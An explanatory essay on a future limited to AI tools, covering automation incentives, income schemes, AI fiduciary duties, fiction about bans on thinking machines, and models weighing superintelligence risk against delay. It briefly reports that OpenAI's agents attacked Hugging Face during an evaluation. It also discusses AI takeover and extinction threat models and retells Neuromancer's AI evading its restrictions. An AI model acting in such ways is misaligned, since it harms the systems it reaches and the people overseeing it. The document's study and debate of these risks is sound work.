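Acemoglu and colleagues blame companies' incentives for the shortage of such tools. A manager may prefer to automate a skilled job even when doing so lowers total output, because workers who are easy to replace have less power to bargain for a share of the profits. The tax code also encourages automation. An earlier study by Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo put the effective US tax on labour at 25% or more and on software and equipment at about 5%.

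Suppose a worker costs $50,000 before tax, and software that does the same job costs $55,000. With a 25% tax on the worker and a 5% tax on the software, the company pays $62,500 for the worker or $57,750 for the software, so it buys the software even though the software uses more resources. With a 15% tax on both, the worker costs $57,500 and the software $63,250, so the company keeps the worker. Equal taxes remove a reason to automate wastefully, but the company would still replace the worker if the software cost $20,000.

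Tax is one of nine policies in the programme. Governments could also fund research on collaboration between people and AI, limit workplace surveillance, and give workers rights over recordings of their expertise. Health care and education are the most promising places to start, because the government pays for much of both. For example, US public health insurance could pay nurse practitioners to treat more conditions with AI support, if states relaxed the licensing rules that reserve that work for doctors.

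The programme assumes that AI is still too unreliable to replace most experts, which was reasonable in February 2026 but is less so given the agents released since then. The programme would have more time if autonomous agents were limited, and it would give companies a reason to use the permitted tools to create new work.

### Income without a job

Some people would still lose their jobs. Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on the economy, argues that governments should aim for full employment and not rely on cash payments. Irwin and Brown report that he would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Other proposals would pay people whether or not they worked:

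| Scheme | Where the money comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Taxes | High cost, and each new government could cut it |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Shares that the state buys or receives | Takes years to build up |
| Capital dividend funds | National and regional stakes in data centres, robots and automated factories | Returns depend on which assets the funds own |
| Payment for data | AI companies that train on people's work | Pays some people far more than others |

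Basic income has the most evidence behind it. In one large US trial, Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. Recipients worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than people who got $50 a month, and earned about $1,500 a year less, not counting the payments. So most recipients did not stop working, but a three-year trial can't show how people would behave if everyone received the money for life. Paying $1,000 a month to all of the roughly 270 million US adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of GDP.

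A fund that owned part of the AI industry would pay each person:

D = s × π × y

Here s is the fund's share of the companies, π is the profit they pay out as a share of GDP, and y is GDP per person. Suppose AI companies are worth $20 trillion in total and pay out 4% of that each year, which is $800 billion or about 2.6% of US GDP. With GDP at $90,000 per person, a fund that owned a fifth of the companies would pay every American:

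0.2 × 0.026 × $90,000 ≈ $470 a year

Even if the fund owned all the shares, it would pay only about $2,300. For a one-fifth stake to pay $12,000 a year, AI companies would have to pay out two-thirds of GDP, more than all US workers now earn. That could happen if AI did nearly all the work, but a tool-only world is supposed to prevent this. The fund is therefore better as insurance than as a wage, because it would pay little while people had jobs and much more if workers' share of the economy shrank.

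Governments would also have to acquire the shares. Aguirre suggests taxing AI companies and investing part of the revenue. A one-fifth stake in the example costs $4 trillion, so a government investing $200 billion a year would need 20 years to buy it if share prices stayed the same. Countries without large AI companies would have little to tax. Aguirre mentions a more radical fund that all of humanity would own, but dividing the same $160 billion among everyone alive would give each person only about $20 a year.

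Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from an oil fund since 1982, so such payments can last politically. Norway instead uses its oil fund's returns to pay for services through the government budget. The Foresight Institute's Tool AI scenario follows Alaska's model and calls its dividends "universal basic capital". One reader of the scenario argued that ownership could also give people influence after they had lost the bargaining power that comes with a job. That would depend on who voted the fund's shares.

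Supporters of "data dignity" want people to receive royalties when their work trains AI. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies. A single payment of that size helps an author but doesn't replace a salary, and people who hadn't published anything weren't paid. Data payments might matter more to skilled employees. Acemoglu and colleagues warn that companies increasingly train AI on their own experts' work, and few people would willingly train their own replacement.

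### Loyal assistants and trustworthy evidence

Aguirre proposes AI assistants that would owe their users a fiduciary duty, like a lawyer's duty to a client, so an assistant helping someone choose insurance could not favour a company that paid its developer. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* applies the duty more narrowly, to AI in fields such as health, finance, law and therapy. It also includes duties to report certain dangers, so a therapy chatbot might sometimes have to disclose what a user had said.

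Such a duty seems to help when the adviser is human. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* compared retirement products sold under different US state laws. Where advisers had a fiduciary duty, the products returned about a quarter of a percentage point more each year after allowing for risk. The duty would be harder to enforce on AI. A court can ask a human adviser about a commission, but a model might favor one product because of its training data, without anyone having intended it.

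Tools that trace where information comes from are further along. Under the C2PA standard, a camera can attach a digital signature to a photograph when someone takes it. Editing software adds a signed record of each change, and anyone who opens the file can check whether the record is intact. This can show that a picture came from a particular camera, but not whether the photographer staged the scene. The tools Aguirre proposes would extend this chain of records to written claims, so that a reader could check each step behind a claim about a vaccine, for example.

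### Deliberation with AI

Researchers have run some smaller trials of Aguirre's idea of a city that residents could talk to. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator on small groups in Britain. Each person wrote an opinion on a political question. The system drafted several statements for the group, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose the one with the broadest support. It then revised that statement after members criticised it.

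Across experiments with more than 5,000 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Group members' views also moved closer together, which didn't happen when people exchanged opinions without a mediator. However, the human mediators had no professional training. The groups also had no decisions to make, and people may compromise less easily when the result could raise their taxes.

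In 2015 Taiwan's government used simpler software, Polis, to help decide how to regulate Uber, the taxi app. The government invited people to vote on one another's short statements. Polis grouped participants by how they voted and highlighted statements that had support across the groups. Several of these, including requirements for insurance and licensed drivers, influenced the regulations that followed. The government chose which questions to put to the public, as it would with any AI mediator.

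AI can also change what people believe. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, a short conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A dishonest operator could use the same ability to spread conspiracy theories, so public debate would depend heavily on the rules for loyalty and sources.

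### Is needed work a benefit?

Suppose these arrangements worked and everyone had enough money. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what people would do in a "solved world", where machines did everything better. People would lose more than paid work. They could still exercise, shop or raise children, but a pill might keep them fit, an AI might know their taste better than they did, and a robot might be a better parent. Bostrom calls this "deep redundancy" because people would no longer need to make an effort even for private goals.

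In Bostrom's view, people living such a life could still have pleasure, rich experiences and activities they enjoyed for their own sake. They could set themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole. Some purposes, such as keeping a promise to a friend, would also require a particular person. Chess supports part of this argument, since millions of people still play it although computers have beaten the best players for decades.

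A tool-only world would avoid deep redundancy, at least for a long time, because people would still have to choose goals, direct research, judge whether an answer made sense and look after one another. There is some evidence that being needed is good for people. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues randomly offered Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh either paid work or the same money without work. Work improved their mental wellbeing far more than cash alone, and two-thirds of the workers said they would keep working for a while without pay. But the refugees had few other ways to fill their days, so people with more freedom might benefit less.

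People may not need much work to get this benefit. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues followed about 70,000 people in Britain and found that moving into a job of up to eight hours a week was associated with better mental health, while longer hours brought no clear further gain. A tool-only world could therefore share out the remaining work and shorten the working week. Much of today's work is also dull, painful or dangerous, and someone doing it, such as a roofer with a bad back, might find little dignity in being needed.

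The limit on AI could also create work that is necessary only because of the rules. A radiologist who catches cancers that the software misses is doing a job with a real purpose. But if the software would do better alone and the law still requires a radiologist's signature, the radiologist is closer to Bostrom's golfer, except that the rule can harm patients.

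## What have novelists imagined in worlds that forbid thinking machines?

The longest accounts of life under a ban on thinking machines are in fiction. Since the nineteenth century, novelists and later game designers have imagined who would enforce such a ban, who would do the machines' work and how people would evade the ban. Most of these fictional bans forbid much more than a tool-only world would.

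### Samuel Butler's cut-off date

In June 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the name Cellarius. Butler argues that machines evolve too, because people keep the useful ones and abandon the rest, and that they are changing far faster than any animal. He concludes that people are building their own successors, and will one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expects the machines to treat people kindly, since they would need people to feed and repair them. He nevertheless calls for the destruction of every machine, and says that if this is impossible, people are already enslaved.

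His satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) turns a milder version of this demand into law. A traveller crosses a mountain range into an unknown country, where a magistrate confiscates his watch and puts it in a museum full of broken steam engines. The inhabitants live roughly as Europeans did in the twelfth or thirteenth century. Four or five hundred years earlier, a professor's book had persuaded them to destroy their recent machinery and forbid all new inventions.

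The professor's book makes a more careful case than the letter:

- The Earth was once a hot, lifeless ball, and consciousness appeared on it anyway. A new kind of mind could appear in machines.
- Machines need people in order to reproduce, but red clover needs bumblebees, and nobody says that clover can't reproduce.
- No existing machine is dangerous. The danger is the speed at which machines are improving.
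- People won't resist, because each step makes them more comfortable. Most will accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing at a lower price.

The last point anticipates the argument about gradual disempowerment by 150 years. The only serious reply in the novel comes from a writer who regards machines as detachable limbs, so that a spade lengthens the arm and a train is a foot that 500 people can own at once. This view resembles Barak's forklift, which adds strength without having goals of its own. The Erewhonians found the professor more convincing.

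The professor wanted to abolish at least the last 300 years of inventions, and preferably 500. The two sides settled on 271 after arguing for several years about a mangle, a machine for pressing laundry, which they finally ruled dangerous. A cut-off date is easy to enforce, because an inspector only needs to know how old an invention is. But age is a poor guide to danger, as the mangle shows. Aguirre's cap on computation is a better guide, but computation is also an easily counted proxy for danger.

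The ban led to a civil war that halved the population. The anti-machine side fought with the most advanced weapons available and invented new ones, then burned the engineers' workshops and books. By the time the traveller arrives, the ban takes almost no effort to enforce. Scholars have worked out what the broken machines did, but they study them as an English collector might study flint arrowheads, with no wish to use them.

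Contact with outsiders seems to have weakened the ban. In the sequel, *Erewhon Revisited* (1901, also at Project Gutenberg), the traveller returns after 20 years and meets a professor carrying a watch exactly like the one the magistrate took. The country also has a new religion based on the traveller.

Butler may not have agreed with his professor. In his prefaces to *Erewhon*, he denies that the machine chapters make fun of Darwin and hints that their real target was another book's "specious misuse of analogy". He also mentions a second newspaper article, written from a different point of view, which led him to a theory of life he thought quite sound. That point of view was probably that machines are limbs, the position that loses the debate in the novel.

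### Frank Herbert's *Dune*

Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) takes place more than 10,000 years after the Butlerian Jihad, a 93-year revolt against computers, thinking machines and conscious robots. The revolt's chief commandment has become scripture: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind."

In *Dune notes*, Gwern collects what Herbert's novels reveal about the revolt and argues that it was not a war against murderous robots. People had handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, which let "other men with machines" enslave them. In a later novel, the emperor Leto II says the revolt targeted "a machine-attitude as much as the machines", because people had let machines make judgments they should have made themselves. This is closer to the objection to replacing people in the Pro-Human AI Declaration than to the fear of an AI that escapes control.

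Highly trained people do the machines' work. Mentats memorise, calculate and analyse. The Spacing Guild's navigators take a drug called spice, which lets them foresee a safe course between the stars. The Bene Gesserit, an order of women, train in politics, persuasion and control of the body. One of their leaders says that losing the machines "took away a crutch" and forced human minds to develop. One Mentat tells his employer that he could outperform the old computers. This claim is the least believable part of the arrangement, because training can greatly improve a person's arithmetic but won't enable them to do a billion multiplications a second.

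These substitutes are scarce, so whoever controls them is powerful. *History and Historical Effect in Frank Herbert's Dune* (DiTommaso, 1992) traces much of the empire's inequality to the revolt. The best training goes to people of the highest rank, and a rigid feudal order keeps everyone else in place. A peasant on the desert planet Arrakis would probably never earn enough to leave it. The Guild has a monopoly on space travel and so controls much of the empire's banking, trade and military policy. Its navigators always choose the safest course, which Herbert says leads "ever downward into stagnation".

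The ban can't explain all of this. Spice comes from only one planet, so the Guild would have a fragile monopoly even if computers were legal. Herbert also invented personal shields that make guns nearly useless, which helps explain why trained swordsmen matter so much.

Human substitutes also have loyalties of their own. In *Children of Dune* (1976), the ruler Alia no longer trusts her husband, a Mentat, and wishes she had a compliant machine instead.

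Rich and powerful people get around the commandment. One noble household owns an illicit fencing machine. The planet Ix earns its living by building devices that imitate the mind, some barely legal and others illegal. Leto II keeps his secret journals on an Ixian machine that records his thoughts, and Ixian navigation machines eventually break the Guild's monopoly. Leto is also trying to prevent a future in which machines hunt down the last humans. *Dune notes* infers that those machines would descend from Ix's self-guided weapons, which would mean that 10,000 years of prohibition had postponed the danger without removing it.

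### How the prequels changed the Jihad

After Herbert died in 1986, his son Brian and Kevin J. Anderson wrote *Dune: The Butlerian Jihad* (2002), which turned the revolt into a war of liberation against a machine intelligence called Omnius. According to GlobalSecurity's page *Butlerian Jihad*, Serena Butler, in her grief, begins the struggle to free humans from their "machine masters".

The prequels make the ban much easier to justify, but they change which machines are dangerous. An AI that always obeyed its owner would solve the problem in the prequels, whereas in Herbert's original, obedient machines let some people enslave others. A tool-only world would face Herbert's problem, because its tools would do what their owners wanted.

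*Dune notes* makes a good case that the prequels contradict the original. Alia has inherited her ancestors' memories of the revolt, so she would hardly consider machines trustworthy if one had tried to exterminate humanity. Willis McNelly, who edited *The Dune Encyclopedia*, also recalled he and Frank Herbert had planned a prequel with a different plot. However, Brian Herbert said he had found his father's notes for a seventh novel, and Frank Herbert's glossary does mention conscious robots.

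Herbert himself did not fear a machine takeover. In a book about home computers, he wrote that computers defeating human intelligence made good drama but "ain't gonna happen".

### Narrower limits

In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), AIs are legal but are forbidden to make themselves smarter. An international force called the Turing police can destroy any AI that tries, using hardware built into every AI. A rich family owns two AIs, one of which, Wintermute, secretly recruits a hacker to remove the restrictions so that it can merge with the other. Wintermute kills the Turing agents who arrest the hacker, and the merger succeeds. The police were watching the AIs, but the plan began with a member of the family that owned them, who had given Wintermute the drive to merge.

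*Mass Effect* (2007), a video game series, draws the line closest to the one a tool-only world would draw. The galaxy's governing council allows "virtual intelligences", which answer questions and run equipment without being self-aware, but tightly restricts full AI. The standard warning against full AI is the history of the geth, robots that a people called the quarians built as simple labourers. The quarians kept improving the robots and linking them together until the geth began to ask about their own existence. The quarians tried to shut them down, lost the war that followed and fled their home planet. Nobody had decided to build a full AI, so a ban would have helped only if someone had noticed in time what the geth were becoming.

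The third game complicates that lesson, because the player can learn that the quarians attacked first and can sometimes make peace between the two sides. A secretive human organisation has also installed a full AI in the player's ship, where it becomes a trusted member of the crew.

*Warhammer 40,000*, a tabletop war game first published in 1987, has the bleakest version. After an ancient revolt by machines called the Men of Iron, the human empire treats AI as an abomination. A priesthood based on Mars controls technology, performs repairs as rituals and regards most invention as close to heresy. Instead of AI, it uses servitors for much of its routine work. These are human beings whose brains the priests have partly removed and replaced with machinery.

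In Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), physics limits machines, so no law is needed. The galaxy is divided into zones with different physics, and machines can't become superintelligent in the zone that contains Earth. They can farther out, where a human expedition wakes an ancient and hostile superintelligence. The heroes stop it by extending Earth's zone outwards, which wrecks countless civilisations whose machines no longer work. Butler's professor had warned of something similar, comparing a sudden loss of steam power to a doubling of the population with no extra food. A limit on machines does much less harm if it is imposed before people depend on them.

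### Banks's Culture

Iain M. Banks imagined the opposite future in his Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* (1987). The Culture is a civilisation run largely by Minds, superintelligent machines that inhabit and operate its ships and artificial worlds. Its human citizens don't need money or work, can expect to live for several centuries, and spend their time on games, love affairs, art and travel. The Minds are mostly kind and often funny. The Culture is a more attractive society than any of those with a ban.

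Banks took the Culture's critics seriously. The main character of *Consider Phlebas* fights for a religious empire against the Culture because he thinks the Culture's people have surrendered to their machines. In *The Player of Games* (1988), the Culture's best game player is bored with his easy success and agrees to compete in a distant empire where a game determines who becomes emperor. He finally does something that matters, but the Minds chose it for him, and he learns only afterwards how thoroughly the machines had manipulated him.

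The Culture works because Banks made its Minds benevolent. His novels don't explain how to build such machines, and that unsolved problem leads Tegmark and others to want a limit. The novels do show what people might want from superintelligence if the problem were solved.

### What the banned worlds have in common

| World | What does the work instead | Who gains most | How the ban frays |
|---|---|---|---|
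| *Erewhon* | Hand labour and old machines | Nobody obvious | A foreigner arrives with a watch |
| *Dune* | Mentats, navigators and the Bene Gesserit | Nobles and the Guild | The rich buy forbidden devices |
| *Neuromancer* | AIs held below a limit | The AIs' wealthy owners | An owner plans for her AIs to merge |
| *Warhammer 40,000* | Servitors and ritual | The priesthood of Mars | Priests do forbidden research |
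| *Mass Effect* | Virtual intelligences | Most of the galaxy | Tools gradually become intelligent, and some groups build AI in secret |
| *A Fire Upon the Deep* | People and simpler machines | Nobody obvious | Explorers leave the zone |

In several of these worlds, people still need calculations that only the forbidden machines could do easily, so they use other people as computers. Mentats at least have high status. In Vinge's prequel *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), a conquering society uses a brain infection to make experts obsessed with a single task, because software can't do the work. In Sean McMullen's *Souls in the Great Machine* (1999), set in a future where electrical devices no longer work, a librarian builds a computer out of captives doing arithmetic. A world that kept ordinary computers and narrow AI would have little reason to do any of this, so the pattern is a warning against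 making a ban too broad.

Monopoly and stagnation tend to go together in these stories. The Guild and the priesthood of Mars both control something that nobody else can supply, so progress by anyone else threatens them. A real limit on AI could create similar interests if only a few licensed companies were allowed to run powerful models.

The bans that last longest rely on belief. *Dune*'s commandment is scripture and *Warhammer*'s rule belongs to a state religion, and each survives for thousands of years. Erewhonian law treats a forbidden invention as a case of typhus, a grave crime in a country that punishes illness. The Turing police have only agents and hardware, and they fail within one novel. Belief can outlive the memory of the original danger, but a society that holds a limit sacred can't easily ask whether that limit is still right. That would be a serious problem for plans such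 as Tegmark's, which would lift the limit once someone proved that AGI was safe.

### Fiction as evidence

None of this shows what a real ban would do. Yudkowsky gave the standard warning in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), though according to LessWrong's *Generalization From Fictional Evidence* he first described the fallacy in a 2003 talk. He noticed that people who hear about advanced AI often ask whether it led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. They reason as if the film's events had happened on another planet and might happen again here, even though they know it isn't a prophecy.

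A forecaster can also assign probabilities to several outcomes, but a novelist has to choose one and fill in the details, which makes it feel more likely than it is. In *Dune*, for example, a ban leads to elite training, then monopolies, then feudal rule and finally stagnation. Even if each step had a 70% chance of following from the one before, all four would happen only about 24% of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24).

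Yudkowsky admits to making the mistake himself. When someone cited a weak character in another Vinge novel as evidence that linking brains to computers wouldn't help much, he protested that the character had lost most of his equipment, then realised he was arguing about a fictional person.

The needs of a plot push these novels toward bans that get broken. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's remark that a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct would not be much fun to watch, even if that were likelier than a heroic victory over robots. A ban that everyone obeyed would make an equally dull story. Readers who meet a forbidden machine in the first chapter expect somebody to switch it on, so the number of broken bans in fiction is almost no evidence of how often people would break a real one.

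Many of the bans also exist for the author's convenience. Vinge had argued that superintelligence would make the future impossible for novelists to imagine, and his zones let him write an interstellar story with characters readers could understand. Herbert's commandment against thinking machines let him write a plot in which a teenager with a knife decides the fate of an empire.

Fiction is more useful as a source of questions. Butler asked who would decide whether to ban the mangle, and regulators will have to answer the same question for every tool near the limit. Herbert asked who would gain from scarce human skills, and *Mass Effect* raises the question of whether anyone would notice a permitted tool turning into something else. People can study these questions with real evidence, such as the history of guilds or tests of current AI systems. Designers of a limit could also use the stories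 to look for failures they had missed, without assuming that any of those failures is likely.

These worlds are rarely good places to live. Erewhon is one of the better ones, with healthy people, handsome towns and carefully farmed fields, but it imprisons the sick. The galaxy of *Mass Effect* is prosperous and mostly peaceful until an invasion begins, and its citizens have capable software, good medicine and interesting work. It is also the only one of these settings whose law separates tools from full AI roughly as a tool-only world would. The miserable examples mostly have much broader bans, or other troubles that their authors added for the story.

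## What would be lost if superintelligence were never built?

In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, people live for centuries because benevolent machines look after them. If superintelligence were the only way to give real people such long lives, a society that never built it would leave all its members to die of old age. This objection also applies, less strongly, to a temporary limit, because some people would die while waiting.

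### How many deaths is a delay worth?

About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.7% of humanity. Suppose a superintelligence would end death, but had a chance p of killing everyone when it arrived. A delay that removed the risk completely would save a fraction p of humanity on average, and would cost 0.7% of humanity a year. The two balance when the delay lasts:

t = p / 0.007

If p is 10%, safety is worth a delay of about 14 years, roughly the wait until 2040 in the plan that Rodriguez and Cox describe. The delay falls to 17 months if p is 1% and rises to 71 years if p is 50%.

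Experts disagree about p enough to change the answer. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years "a reasonable number" to give governments but said on another occasion that he really thought the danger was above 50%. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts it at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*.

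The calculation also assumes that the delay removes all of the risk. If 14 years of research only halved a 10% risk, the delay would lead to twice as many deaths as it prevented. But if tools would prevent half of all deaths without superintelligence, each year of waiting would lead to the deaths of only 0.35% of humanity, and removing a 10% risk would justify a delay of about 29 years.

### If the limit is permanent

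Under a permanent limit the deaths never stop adding up. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching a superintelligence that could do this, with a chance x of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if:

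(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any x below 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33% (1 − 40/60).

Better tools would barely lower the 97% threshold unless they slowed ageing. Doubling the average person's remaining life to 80 years would only lower the threshold to 94%. It would fall to 50% if remaining life reached 700 years, and to zero at 1,400 years. Bostrom tests how such therapies would affect the best time to build superintelligence, but doesn't estimate how likely they are. One reader of the version he posted on LessWrong, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, considered this a glaring omission, since the argument rests on superintelligence being the only way to save these lives.

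### When would be the best time?

Most of Bostrom's paper is about when to launch. In the simplest version, the risk starts at p₀ and safety research reduces it at a steady rate r. People die at a rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens after:

t = (1/r) × ln( p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) )

Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5% a year, because people have 40 years left on average. That is reasonable over a lifetime, but it is more than three times the share of people who actually die in a year, so it exaggerates the cost of a short delay. The table gives the best delay if research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year:

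| Risk at the start | Bostrom's death rate (2.5%) | Current death rate (0.7%) | Tools halve the current rate (0.35%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No delay | 5.5 years | 13 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 12 years | 20 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 21 years | 28 years |

The last two columns somewhat overstate the longer delays because today's population will age and its death rate will rise. Even so, Bostrom's case for hurrying rests partly on the figure he chose for deaths.

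Narrow AI tools can greatly reduce the number of deaths that occur while waiting for superintelligence. Bostrom gives the example of a therapy that cuts age-related decline by 90% within five years. With that therapy, fewer people would die during a 50-year wait than during a ten-year wait now. He doubts that AI short of AGI would achieve this quickly, because treatments have to go through trials and then reach billions of people.

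His practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. He reasons that researchers can learn most about safety when they have the real system to study. A world that built only AI tools would never reach that stage. But the advice assumes that a finished AGI can do little harm while researchers study it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and a more capable system might also cause harm before it is deployed.

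### What the calculation leaves out

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. He says he would not endorse this view all things considered, and that he is working out what one part of ethics implies. He also warns that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy.

Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied that existing people want more than long and healthy lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. In the surgery comparison, a planner decides when to operate without asking what the patient wants.

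The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects mainly on grounds of consent. He thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a risk. He also expects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Nobody seems to have asked them in those terms, though the US poll in which 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until it was proven safe is consistent with his prediction. Majority consent would not solve a problem Bostrom raises, which is that people who are old, sick or poor have the most to gain from an early launch, and a healthy majority could outvote them and delay it.

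Some outcomes may also be worse than extinction. Another reader pointed out that if powerful people made a superintelligence obey only them, everyone else could end up in permanent servitude. The surgery model omits this outcome, and including it would favour waiting.

The results also change a lot if people care even slightly about future generations. One reader modified the model so that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for them. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the original model puts the launch at about nine years, when the risk of extinction is still 32%. The modified model puts it at about 22 years, when the risk is 16%.

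### Astronomical waste

Bostrom's best-known argument about delay leads to almost the opposite conclusion. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he calculated that the galaxies around our own could support about 10²³ people at a time, even if people remained biological. Each second of delay in settling those galaxies therefore loses about 10¹⁴ potential lives.

Bostrom argued that anyone who counts future lives equally should put safety far ahead of speed. The galaxies will last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would lose less than 1% of potential future lives, while extinction would lose all of them. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years.

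The remaining reason to hurry is that something else might destroy humanity during the wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares this background risk with the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. It is worth waiting as long as another year of safety work adds more to humanity's chance of survival than the year's other dangers take away. If b is the yearly risk of another catastrophe, the launch should happen when the AI risk has fallen to:

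b / (b + r)

Suppose b is 0.1%, a figure chosen only for illustration, and research again removes a tenth of the AI risk each year. Society should then wait until the risk falls to about 0.9%, which takes 22 years if it starts at 10%. In Bostrom's model of existing people, society should launch superintelligence as soon as the risk is below 19%. Binder was nevertheless surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and notes that selfish decision-makers would accept a higher risk.

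### Stagnation and other dangers

By the same reasoning, a permanent limit is much worse than a delay, because it could lose nearly all of the future, while a delay of a million years loses only a tiny part. Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as one that either destroys intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically reduces its potential. One of his categories is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never develops most possible technology.

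A tool-only world wouldn't necessarily stagnate, because people with good tools would keep making discoveries. Bostrom's estimate for biological humans doesn't depend on a superintelligence flying the ships. If such a world settled the galaxies a million years late, it would lose about 0.1% of a billion-year future. Never building superintelligence would be a catastrophe in Bostrom's sense only if people could never do these things without it, or if they died out first.

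Extinction is the more immediate concern. At 0.1% a year, the background risk adds up to 10% in 105 years, which equals the one-time risk from building superintelligence that the limit was meant to avoid. Bostrom expects a superintelligence with the right goals to help prevent wars and counter engineered pandemics. He also fears a long stay at the stage just before superintelligence, when specialised AI can already help people make biological weapons and no stronger AI exists to stop them. A world that permanently limited itself to AI tools would remain at that stage.

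How much this matters depends on whether defensive tools can reduce the yearly risk. If better vaccines, air filters and disease monitoring cut that risk from 0.1% to 0.01%, it would take more than 1,000 years to add up to 10%. A superintelligence might also speed up the discovery of Nielsen's "recipes for ruin".

### Waiting, rushing and never starting

Aguirre answers all these arguments by pointing to an asymmetry between waiting and rushing. *Engineering the future* argues that even if AGI has some enormous benefit that tools can't provide, "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards" after a safe delay.

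For people alive today, "almost everyone" is true only if the wait is short, since about 7% of them would die in ten years and many more in 50. If we count everyone who might ever live, it is true of any wait that ends. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, considers realistic cases in which humanity survives only by slowing AI development. He argues that if such cases exist, people who reject slowing down are in effect planning to die in them. He therefore wants society at least to be able to slow down, even if it never does.

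The asymmetry disappears if a society that waits never starts again. Bostrom compares such a society to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but always decides to wait another minute. Officials could keep postponing a launch in the same way, especially if they were neither very old nor very ill. A strict global ban would also leave nowhere for development to continue. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, by the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026), argues that AI's recent progress has depended on a huge rise in investment, and that investors who lost their money in a pause might not come back.

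Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds it hard to understand the fear that halting work on superintelligence would mean never getting it. She compares it to a person on fire refusing to be put out in case they can never get warm again. If superintelligence is as valuable as its supporters think, people are unlikely to forget about it. The speed with which companies turned chatbots into agents supports her, since it suggests that the commercial pressure to restart would be strong. That evidence is less reassuring for a ban that has lasted for generations, when the engineers have retired and the public has come to see superintelligence as shameful.

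Governments could reduce the danger by making the limit expire unless they renew it. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends this for major new laws and institutions, and cites Thomas Jefferson's view that every law should lapse after 19 years. It also describes Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, which countries created under interim agreements, with negotiations for a final version starting five years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the US to join. The drawback is that a single powerful country could end the AI limit by refusing to renew it, even if nobody had solved the safety problem.

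### Is a human-scale future enough?

Some people would see little loss in never building superintelligence. On one such view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond that age adds little. If that is right, extending life to 1,400 years has much less value, and young people have more to lose than to gain from gambling on superintelligence.

Bostrom thinks people who hold this view are confusing age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, but it provides no evidence about whether they would want another thousand years or would risk other people's lives to get them.

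A future limited to Earth could also be very large. If ten billion people lived here at a time, for 100 years each, over the next 500 million years, the total would be about 5 × 10¹⁶ people, roughly 400,000 times as many as have lived so far. "Astronomical Waste" gives far larger numbers, but someone can reasonably think that a future doesn't have to be as big as possible to be good.

Others doubt that the larger future would belong to people. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) discusses what AI successors would have to be like for their future to be worth having. They might not be conscious, might act as a single mind instead of many individuals, and might have no interest in art, music or philosophy. If the machines that filled the galaxies felt nothing, they would not count toward the 10¹⁴ lives a second in Bostrom's argument.

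*The standard case for delaying AI* argues that the usual case for delay seems to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions. If only total wellbeing matters, as some utilitarians hold, it makes no difference whether people or machines have it, and an AI takeover might not eliminate future wellbeing the way an asteroid that killed everyone would. Astral Codex Ten replies with a story about an alien fleet that comes to kill everyone and take the Earth. The aliens may be conscious and more advanced than humans, but people would still be justified in fighting them, because humans have a right not to be killed. On this view, machines could be acceptable successors only if they didn't take over by force.

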